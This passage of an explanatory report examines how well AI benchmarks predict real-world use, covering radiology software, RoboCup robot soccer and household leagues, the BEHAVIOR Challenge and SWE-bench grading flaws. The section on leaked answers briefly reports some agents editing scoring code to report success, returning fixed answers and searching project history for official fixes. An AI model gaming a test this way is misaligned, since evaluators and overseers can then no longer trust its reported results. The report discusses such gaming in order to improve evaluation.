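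False alarms are a further problem when a disease is rare. A hospital in Ningbo, China, has run DAMO's pancreatic cancer program on more than 240,000 scans and found 84 cancers. The developers say the program correctly clears 99.9% of people without the disease. At that rate, it would have raised about 240 false alarms, roughly three for every cancer found, and a doctor has to investigate each one. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection programs can slow radiologists down for this reason.

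The other explanation is that the rules would limit the use of even a perfect program. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software work alone would lose that income and save only part of the radiologist's time. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR addressed this by promising to pay for damages caused by the software's mistakes if the clinic follows the instructions.

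The two explanations are hard to separate, since some of the rules exist because of the errors. Gans points out that insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a faulty program can harm many patients before anyone notices. So their refusal is partly a judgement about accuracy.

A better test would run one fixed version of a program at a dozen hospitals that had not helped develop it. The program would read every scan, including the blurred ones, while radiologists worked as usual without seeing its answers. Researchers would compare the program's readings and the radiologists' readings with what doctors later found out about each patient. If the program did much worse than the radiologists, changing the law would not make it ready. If it did as well and hospitals still could not afford to use it without radiologists, the rules would be the obstacle.

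Software that is allowed to work alone in Europe still needs a doctor's signature in most American hospitals, so the number of scans that European hospitals report without a radiologist would show how much permission affects adoption. Adoption figures alone would not show whether the software improves diagnosis. American radiologists used the old mammography software for years while Medicare paid them to, but they found no more cancer with it than without it.

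Whether rules or capability is the main limit on AI use probably differs by task. For most of the past decade, a collection of single-purpose programs could not have replaced someone who reads the whole scan, whatever the rules allowed. RADAR, which is only months old, is the first serious challenge to that. In breast screening, the rules may already matter more than capability. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD found that AI on its own detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 93% to 104%.

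## Tests that respond to the system: RoboCup's soccer and household leagues

Since 1997, RoboCup has tested robots on tasks where their actions affect what they face next, first in soccer and from 2006 in household chores. The cars driving in traffic in 2007 faced the same difficulty, whereas a system that misreads one mammogram doesn't change the next one. A robot that knocks over a glass while setting a table has to carry on with a wet table and broken glass.

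### How one mistake leads to others

Many robots learn by imitation. A person does the task many times, often by steering the robot, and the software learns to predict what the person would do in each situation. Engineers can then test the software much as the ImageNet organisers tested entries, by showing it recorded situations and counting how often it picks the wrong action. We can call that error rate e and the number of steps in the task T.

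If the steps were independent, as they are in a static test, the software would average eT mistakes per run. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is one mistake in every ten runs.

But the recordings contain only situations that a competent person got into. After one mistake, the robot may be in a situation that no recording covers, where it is much more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way until the total grows with the square of the task's length. The expected number of mistakes can then be as high as

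eT²

For the same robot, that is 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes per run, a hundred times as many as in the static test.

A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose that after its first mistake the robot gets every later step wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is roughly e. A first mistake at step 1 spoils 100 steps, one at step 2 spoils 99, and so on, so the expected number of mistakes is about

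0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5

About nine runs in ten are still perfect, but in the rest the robot gets half the task wrong on average. Doubling the task's length doubles the expected number of mistakes in the static test and roughly quadruples it in the test that responds to the robot.

The figure of 10 is an upper limit, and a robot that can recover from its mistakes will do much better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that the total grows only in proportion to T if two conditions hold. A competent person must be able to recover from any mistake within a few steps, and the error rate must be measured in situations that the robot itself gets into. To meet the second condition, they let partly trained software attempt the task, asked an expert what it should have done in each situation it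 reached, added those answers to the training data and trained it again. This worked better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

Whether the first condition holds depends on the task. A car that drifts towards the edge of the track can steer back, but a robot that drops an egg can't undo the damage.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) tested how well a real robot recovered from failures while making filter coffee, a task that takes about four minutes. After the robot failed at either of two steps that involve handling the filter, its ordinary software simply tried again, and succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. When the researchers added a small component that used the history of the failed attempt, and left the rest of the software unchanged, the robot succeeded in 94 and 82 trials.

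A forecaster therefore can't predict how a robot will do on a long task from its error rate on recorded examples. Two robots with the same error rate can perform very differently over a whole run if only one can recover from its mistakes.

### Robot soccer from 1997 to 2026

In soccer, the opponents also respond to what a robot does. When RoboCup's founders set the goal of beating the human World Cup winners by 2050, nobody could build a humanoid robot that played soccer. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) dates the first humanoid contest to 2002, and that contest consisted of limited challenges rather than a full game.

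The organisers therefore split the problem into leagues. Teams in the simulation leagues have no physical robots to maintain, so they can concentrate on tactics and teamwork. In the Standard Platform League, every team used the same model of robot, so only the software differed. The Humanoid League required human-like bodies and senses. Its roadmap makes the game harder over the years, for example by enlarging the pitch towards the size people play on.

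This is a sensible way to organise research, but success in one league is weak evidence about the whole problem. For example, a simulated team can excel at passing without having to keep physical robots upright.

In 2026 the organisers merged the Humanoid and Standard Platform leagues. By then most leading teams had stopped building their own robots. According to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026), 38 of the 59 humanoid teams used machines from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics, and those teams won all three divisions. Teams that had once spent much of their time getting a robot to walk could now spend it on vision, decision-making and teamwork.

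On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two teams of humanoid robots played 11 against 11 for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. The match showed that 22 walking robots could play a recognisable game without anyone steering them. The RoboCup Federation called it a breakthrough, but its announcement includes no figures for passes, falls or robots taken off the pitch, so it is hard to tell how well they played. The Next Web described the players as "small" and "wobbly".

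UT Austin's report on its own team (2026) gives a better idea of what still separates robots from human players. The team came fourth out of 22 in a three-a-side competition. The pitch in Incheon was larger than the one at its university, and its robots had trouble finding the ball and working out where they were. The team had only two robots and borrowed a third with different cameras and a different version of the built-in software. It spent much of the first two days adapting to the borrowed robot and the new pitch.

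During matches, the robots repeatedly tried to pass free kicks to teammates when none were on the pitch. The striker also took so long to line up its shots that defenders often had time to block them. A static test has no opponents who can react to a weakness like that. The team lost its opening match 1–0 to opponents who defended heavily and left the striker no clear shot.

A match against people would also have to be safe for them. The Next Web mentions a viral video of a Booster robot kicking a penalty through a wall, and reports that robots with such hard kicks have already hurt bystanders at other events.

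Most RoboCup participants don't expect to reach the 2050 goal. Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics*, surveyed 39 of them, who had been involved for nine and a half years on average. For a match in 2050, 27 expected the humans to win, eight the robots and four a draw. Fourteen thought the robots wouldn't score. The median guess for the first full game between humans and robots was 2040.

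The survey is small, and its respondents were self-selected. It may also be out of date, because they ranked movement as both the most important and the most difficult problem, and ready-made robots have since helped most with movement. Still, more than two-thirds of the respondents expected to miss the goal, even though they had good reason to believe in it.

RoboCup soccer has no lag between competition results and real use to measure, because there is no demand for robot soccer players, although warehouse robots did grow out of the competition. Forecasters can instead use the results as evidence of what robots can do when their surroundings keep changing, but even that evidence is hard to extract.

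### Why the scores don't show progress

A soccer result depends on the opponent. Reis (2022), in *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, reports that his team, FC Portugal, won a simulation league in 2022, scoring 84 goals and conceding two. FC Portugal was clearly much better than its rivals, but a merely decent team could have the same record in a league of beginners.

This also hides improvements that all teams share. Better robots from a common supplier can make every match faster and more skilful, but each match still has the same number of winners and losers. One solution is to keep an old champion and play new teams against it. This is fairly easy in simulation, where the old software still runs, but harder with physical robots, because they wear out and their makers stop producing parts.

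RoboCup's household league, RoboCup@Home, avoids this problem by giving points for completing tasks, but its organisers change the tasks and the points every year. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019) reviewed the league's first eleven years in *RoboCup@Home*, drawing on their experience as competitors and referees. They concluded that these changes make it impossible to measure overall progress by comparing scores.

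A robot could improve every year while its score stayed the same or fell, because the organisers changed the rules as robots got better. At first, robots earned a bonus for not bumping into things. Once the organisers considered that problem mostly solved, any collision ended the test. Later they began to encourage useful contact, such as pushing a door open the way a person might with a hip. They also stopped giving points for moving from one room to another, because robots had become good at it.

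The best score in the object-handling tests was 42.5% of the available points in 2015 and 26.3% in 2016. In 2017 it was 6.0% in one test and 5.1% in another. Scores fell in 2017 because the organisers had replaced general handling tests with whole chores.

ImageNet's organisers reused their test pictures, so a falling error rate showed progress on those pictures. RoboCup gave up that kind of comparison by changing its tasks, to stop teams from settling into one set.

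### Pancakes and groceries

RoboCup@Home takes place in a mock apartment typical of the host country. The organisers don't modify it to help the robots, but they have left out steps, rugs and fragile objects. The competition has standard tests, in which the rulebook sets the task, and open demonstrations, in which each team chooses what to show.

The open demonstrations were often impressive. In the 2011 final, the robot Cosero helped a person carry a table and poured pancake mixture. The 2013 champion opened a bottle of beer and handed it to the league's founder. In 2015 a robot poured scrambled eggs into a pan, and other teams showed robots watering plants. Anyone watching could reasonably have concluded that useful household robots were close.

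The organisers then made many of these tasks part of the standard tests. These were the results in 2017:

| Standard test in 2017 | Best score | Fifth-best score |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a person carry things | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Storing groceries | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Setting a table | 5.1% | 2.6% |

In the grocery test, almost no team tried to move an object. When setting the table, the robots picked the objects that were easiest to grasp and skipped the cutlery and the pouring. Weak hardware was part of the problem, since robot arms in the league could usually lift no more than 1.25 kg, too little for a large bottle of soda.

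The carrying score may be a mistake. Matamoros and colleagues print the same five percentages for a speech test that year, and 72.5% of the 390 points they list for carrying is not a whole number. But the contrast doesn't depend on that score, because in 2016 the best robot scored 66.0% for following and guiding a person and only 26.3% for handling objects.

The referees attribute the gap between demonstrations and tests to last-minute tuning, which open demonstrations allow. A team can adjust the robot just before it starts, for instance by checking that the pan is exactly where the arm expects it. In a standard test, the robot has to cope with whatever it finds. If small errors compound, this tuning helps far more than it seems to, because it removes the first error, which would have led to the others.

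The referees didn't test this explanation, and there is at least one other. In a demonstration, a team can show what its robot does best, while a standard test may require something the team has hardly practised. Both explanations are probably partly true, and under either one a demonstration makes the robot look more capable than it is.

A more recent competition shows how much a score can change depending only on which attempts are counted. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot system that completed about 41% of its tasks in simulation. When they counted only the best result for each starting situation across all their past evaluations, the figure rose to 79.5%, which they openly presented as an optimistic upper limit. A company that filmed every attempt and published only the successes could give the same impression without disclosing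 the selection.

Picking the best of three independent attempts would have had about the same effect, since 1 − 0.59³ is also about 79%. A viewer who doesn't know how many attempts a team made therefore can't work out the team's success rate from a video.

### Where the 12% figure comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in RLBench, a simulated test, but at "only 12% of real household tasks". Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the 12% figure and gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples.

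Both figures come from simulations, although most readers would think they compare simulation with reality. The 12% is the winning result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for simulated household robots, and the report's own robotics chapter calls the underlying test a "simulation benchmark".

The main difference between the two tests is task length. RLBench tests single actions, such as picking up an object or stacking a few items. The 2025 BEHAVIOR tasks took a person more than six minutes on average and could involve searching several rooms and handling many objects. A robot that completed each short action 89.4% of the time, with no way to recover from a failure, would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time. The two tests use different tasks and robots, so the match with the BEHAVIOR score is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a gap this large can arise without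 any difference between simulation and reality.

The 12% is also out of date. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the software controls a simulated robot with a wheeled base and two arms. It succeeds fully if it meets every condition of the task, such as having all the food in the fridge and the door closed. Otherwise it gets partial credit for the share of conditions it met. Yelin He and colleagues give the official results for 2026:

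| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit, compared with the average person | 2 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Winner's rate of full success | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's average score with partial credit | 0.260 | 0.683 |

As in RoboCup, the organisers changed the test between the two years, and the new tasks might have been easier. The 2026 contest also included all 50 tasks from 2025, so results on those tasks can be compared more fairly. In its own tests, the 2026 runner-up fully completed them 38.1% of the time, more than three times the 11.2% that the 2025 winner achieved in similar tests with a looser time limit.

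The 2025 winners also entered again but came ninth, even though their score on the old tasks would have won easily a year earlier. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that their main robot software's score on those tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

They also let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, control the robot on 14 tasks where their own software was weak. Its average score was 0.639, against 0.108 for their software. They had chosen those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap exaggerates its overall advantage. Another team, which Yelin He and colleagues cite, used Astra for all 100 tasks and reported a full success rate of 37%.

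Achieving that second result took more than 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation, for chores that people finish in about six. The contest's time limit counts simulated time, so the simulation can pause while the model computes its next action, whereas a pan of milk in a real kitchen would keep heating.

Simulation also helps entrants in other ways. For each of the 100 tasks, the organisers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge provide 200 recordings of people steering the simulated robot through the chore. The tasks all take place in seven simulated houses. People who buy a robot will have different houses and won't want to demonstrate each chore 200 times.

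Results from physical robots are lower than those from simulation, though they are improving. The group that built the coffee-making robot also tested its main software on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, such as storing things and preparing food. The software succeeded in 57.9% of 240 trials, compared with 26.7% for an earlier model that many teams use as a starting point. The same type of software succeeded about 94% of the time on short two-armed tasks in simulation. The tasks differed, so the 36-point gap is only a rough guide to the difference between simulated and real robots.

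Some organisers are moving their tests onto physical machines. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026) describes a 526-team contest that the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT presented as a step beyond simulation scores.

### Robots in real homes

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covers the evidence on robots doing individual chores. It examines whether robots worked without human control, how reliable they were, and whether they could cope with new homes and objects.

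| Chore | State in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Works reasonably reliably in the laboratory |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works reasonably reliably in the laboratory |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limitations, even in the laboratory |
| Taking out the trash | Serious limitations, even in the laboratory |
| Watering plants | Serious limitations, even in the laboratory |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research, with only parts of the task shown |

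A robot's success at folding laundry depends on how varied the items are. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. A commercial laundry can give a robot only towels, but a family's laundry may include many kinds of items.

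Factories can also arrange the work around the robot. Stanford HAI reports that a humanoid robot from Figure AI spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina doing a single job. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time, or about 70 an hour. Stanford HAI describes most other humanoid projects as pilots or plans, with little verified information about how the robots perform.

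Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle for household robots is adapting to new surroundings. Speed matters less, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work. But an owner won't want to retrain the robot after buying new pots or moving the furniture.

NEO, a humanoid from 1X, is the best-known attempt to sell a general household robot. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, published in July, Mielnik (2026) reported that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It would not be fully autonomous at first, and human operators would control it, which raised privacy concerns. In *Home robots can already walk*, published the same month, Vargas (2026) praised NEO's hands, which can sense touch and control their grip, but thought the robot still needed reliable autonomy before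 it could handle everyday chores.

By late October NEO was on sale, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset was still controlling it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). A chore that NEO does by itself while the operator stands by is checked use, but if the operator does the chore through the robot, a person is still doing the housework remotely.

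Robots that do general housework have not yet reached first unsupervised use. Cosero made pancakes in 2011, so the lag is already 15 years. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no general-purpose robot that had even attempted a complete pasta dish or salad.

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, which each do only one chore, reached homes long ago and are now a market worth about $10 billion. Their work is interactive too, but they recover from mistakes easily. A vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair can turn and carry on, and if it misses a patch of floor today, it will probably clean it tomorrow.

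## Automatic graders: what a pass on a coding benchmark counts

Tests of coding agents and the BEHAVIOR Challenge for household robots both use automatic graders, which are programs that determine without human judgement whether an attempt succeeded. These graders make it easy to score thousands of attempts in the same way. But a grader can check only what someone programmed it to check, and software developers care about much more than that.

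### How SWE-bench Verified works

One task in SWE-bench Verified is based on a bug report from a user of SymPy, a mathematics library, about a function that crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent gets the report and a copy of the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It can search the files, run programs and edit the code. Its finished set of changes is called a patch.

The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In the SymPy task, it checks that the function returns the right expression. The second set already passed on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken the parts of the project they cover. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

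Each task in the benchmark comes from a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that the project's maintainers merged into the main version. The developer who proposed the change also supplied tests to check that particular fix, and the benchmark uses the same tests to grade any other fix.

According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the original SWE-bench for flawed tasks. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three developers, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the tests might reject correct solutions or the description was too vague. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new benchmark. The best score by its GPT-4o model was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, with no change to the model.

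The remaining tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour. Almost nine in ten are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Even an honestly earned perfect score would therefore cover only a small part of a programmer's job.

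### From 33% to 97% in two years

The best score rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% a year later and 80.9% in November 2025. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 97.0%, in the table kept by Vals AI, a testing company.

These scores are not all directly comparable, because they depend on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Vals AI runs most models in the same simple harness, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.0%, more than five points below Anthropic's figure. But differences in harness are far too small to explain the rise in scores.

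OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks) and found that leading models had memorised some of the answers. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

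The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the flawed ones, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. Stronger models may be able to guess from the surrounding code what the hidden tests require, or they may remember the official fixes, but the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

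### What maintainers would accept

A patch that passes the tests still has to satisfy the project's maintainers. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches covered 95 tasks, and the agents used five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes.

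METR did not tell its reviewers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. This was a sensible precaution, because *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found in a survey that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when they had passed all the automatic tests. For refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher.

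Maintainers also disagree with each other about what counts as good code. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR used that figure to adjust the agents' results. Suppose maintainers would merge an agent's patch on 34% of the tasks. An agent as good as the original human developers could expect about 68% from the same reviewers, so the adjusted score is

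34 ÷ 68 = 50%

The automatic score needs no adjustment, because the human patches always pass the tests written for them.

On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic one. The five models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks, so METR concluded that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, and the maintainers would have merged fewer than two in five of those patches.

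The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. By a rough calculation, the gap is therefore between 18 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

Maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches didn't fix the bug, some broke other code, and others worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, most of the improvement was in patches that now passed the tests but maintainers rejected for poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on code quality,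 and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and can revise the patch. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because a project would normally require tests.

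Agents do better in projects where developers can ask for revisions. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had merged 73.5% of the agent-written changes it examined. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because those changes were all refactoring and people may give agents jobs they expect agents to do well. Merging is also an imperfect sign of quality, since many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from a standard code-checking tool.

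A forecaster also needs to know whether the gap is growing, since a constant gap is easy to subtract. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. Counting only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, but later models show a similar gap on a harder benchmark. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives each model's success rate before and after taking the quality of its code into account:

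| Model | Passes the basic standard | Also meets the quality standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four by the basic standard and last by the stricter one. The choice of grader changes even the ranking here, whereas the ranking on ImageNet stayed mostly the same with different photographs. But an automatic judge helps score quality on this benchmark, so the second column is not the same as a maintainer's verdict.

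The gap matters less when someone reviews the agent's code than when nobody does. A developer who dislikes a patch can ask the agent for another, though reviewing takes some time. If an agent merges its own code, nobody catches the patches that a maintainer would have rejected. The choice of grader also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judged the patches.

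### Tests that accept wrong patches

Some of the patches that maintainers rejected had real bugs that the tests missed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for more of these missed bugs by strengthening the tests. They used AI models to write tests for parts of the changed code that the original tests never ran. Then they had the models write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to catch them.

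About one in five patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones (2,184 of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

One task asked agents to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the official fix converts it to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting it. They would have failed on a password stored as a number.

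If one in five passing patches contains a functional error, such errors could account for a little under half of the rejections in METR's adjusted figures. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents and tasks. Some of the new tests may also be too strict, although Yu and colleagues loosened those that rejected alternative solutions they judged correct.

### Tests that reject correct patches

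OpenAI's audit mainly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for a change to Pylint, a code-checking tool, required a function named `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the task description, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One task's description included only one bug in a SymPy function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

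Estimates of how common this is vary widely. In 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 of the hardest tasks, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. OpenAI's 82 tasks amount to at least 16% of the benchmark. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

The METR and OpenAI results can be reconciled. A flawed test can wrongly fail an agent only when the agent's patch is correct, and many of the failed patches METR examined were probably wrong anyway. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, which are the tasks most likely to have flawed tests. As agents improve, flawed tests will therefore cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

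OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but it had similar flaws. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

VentureBeat reports an earlier audit by the company Datacurve, which ran ten model configurations on 30 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. It found that the grader rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, an agent that wrote a correct patch for a share c of the tasks would score

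score = 0.76 × c + 0.085 × (1 − c)

| Tasks the agent really solves | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 76% |

A grader with these error rates scores weak agents too high and strong ones too low, so it understates progress. Under it, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, below the 80.3% that a real agent achieved. The sample of 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, or the leading models may have had information about what the tests checked. Datacurve also used an AI judge to decide which patches were correct, and the judge may have made mistakes.

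A grader can also have ordinary bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one while using τ-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. To work out the right result, the grader carries out the correct actions in the agent's database and leaves them there. Chen's software scored each run after this step, so it checked the correct solution instead of the agent's work. It recorded success in 94.3% of 4,320 runs, but the true figure was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. The benchmark's own software avoids the problem by reading the result earlier.

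### Leaked answers and gamed scores

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, so the official fixes are online and can end up in models' training data. To test for this, OpenAI had one of its models question three others about each task. All three could reproduce details of some official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. In another case, the tests for a Django task required an option that the description didn't spell out. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from notes on a later version of Django.

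Memorised answers are a more serious problem for forecasting than the repeated use of ImageNet's test pictures was. Memorising the fix for an old Django bug doesn't help a model fix a new one. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

Agents can also find answers while they work. A project's code often comes with a record of later changes, which may include the fix. A speaker at the AI Engineer World's Fair 2026 reported that some Claude models often searched that record for the official solution, but didn't say how often they found it. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off internet access before it runs the benchmark.

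Other shortcuts exploit the grader. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several benchmarks. Some agents returned a fixed answer that happened to satisfy the test, and others edited the scoring code to report success. A pass obtained this way is not evidence that the agent can do the task.

### Runs that understate ability

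Agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with their ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which errors in using the supplied tools accounted for half or more of the failures. In others, the agent ran out of time, so a small gain in efficiency produced a large gain in accuracy. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, made one model's result 16% too low.

The harness alone can greatly change a model's score. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the tools that Brand and Denain used, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another harness. When Epoch AI improved its harness and raised its limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. A sudden jump on a chart may therefore be partly due to better test conditions.

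Companies can choose a good harness for their agents and let them run longer, so a benchmark with tight limits may underestimate what those companies can achieve. The errors described above don't reliably cancel out, because their sizes depend on the benchmark, the model and the date.

### What better grading would cost

Fresh tasks are the most direct remedy for leaked answers. Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat a task as leaked as soon as they put it online or send it to a model. They would replace fixed benchmarks with a stream of competitions on new tasks. But nobody can repeat such a test later under the same conditions, so scores are hard to compare from one year to the next, as happened in RoboCup's household league.

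New tasks also take work to write. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that people wrote the problems and tests for DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, from scratch. Datacurve's audit found that DeepSWE's grader rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones, so careful writing can remove most grading errors.

Another option is to use code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from private code licensed from companies. The best agent succeeded 38.8% of the time, but there are only ten tasks, and running each one many times doesn't make them more representative. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the grader. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) makes this complaint about OpenAI, which announced a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark without disclosing its contents.

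Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read agents' logs, which record everything an agent saw and did. A log can show that an agent copied an answer, or that it failed because a tool was missing. When they read logs from the airline tasks in τ-bench, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of the agents' ability to succeed five times in a row. A single run can include thousands of steps, so reading every log by hand is impractical. Evaluators can use AI to search the logs, but it makes mistakes, so people have to check its results. Kirgis and colleagues still expect this to cost far less than running more evaluations. Logs are less helpful for judging whether a maintainer would want the code.

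Human judgement deals with that problem directly but takes much more work. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, along with detailed criteria for whether they would merge a solution. Each task took over 40 hours. At that rate, a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified would take more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's full-time work. The best model scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how buyers compare such products, but its criteria are closer to a maintainer's decision than old tests are.

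Ganhotra's proposal would take less work. He wants every published score to come with an account of how people checked the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests have, and what the evaluators did about leaks. He also wants developers to report a separate score for any tasks that are cleaner than the rest. This would give a forecaster some idea of how far to trust the results, though it wouldn't fix a bad benchmark.

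## From agent benchmarks to work done

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark score doesn't show how long the tasks are. An agent that passes 80% of its tests might be doing five-minute chores or week-long projects. METR tries to capture this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

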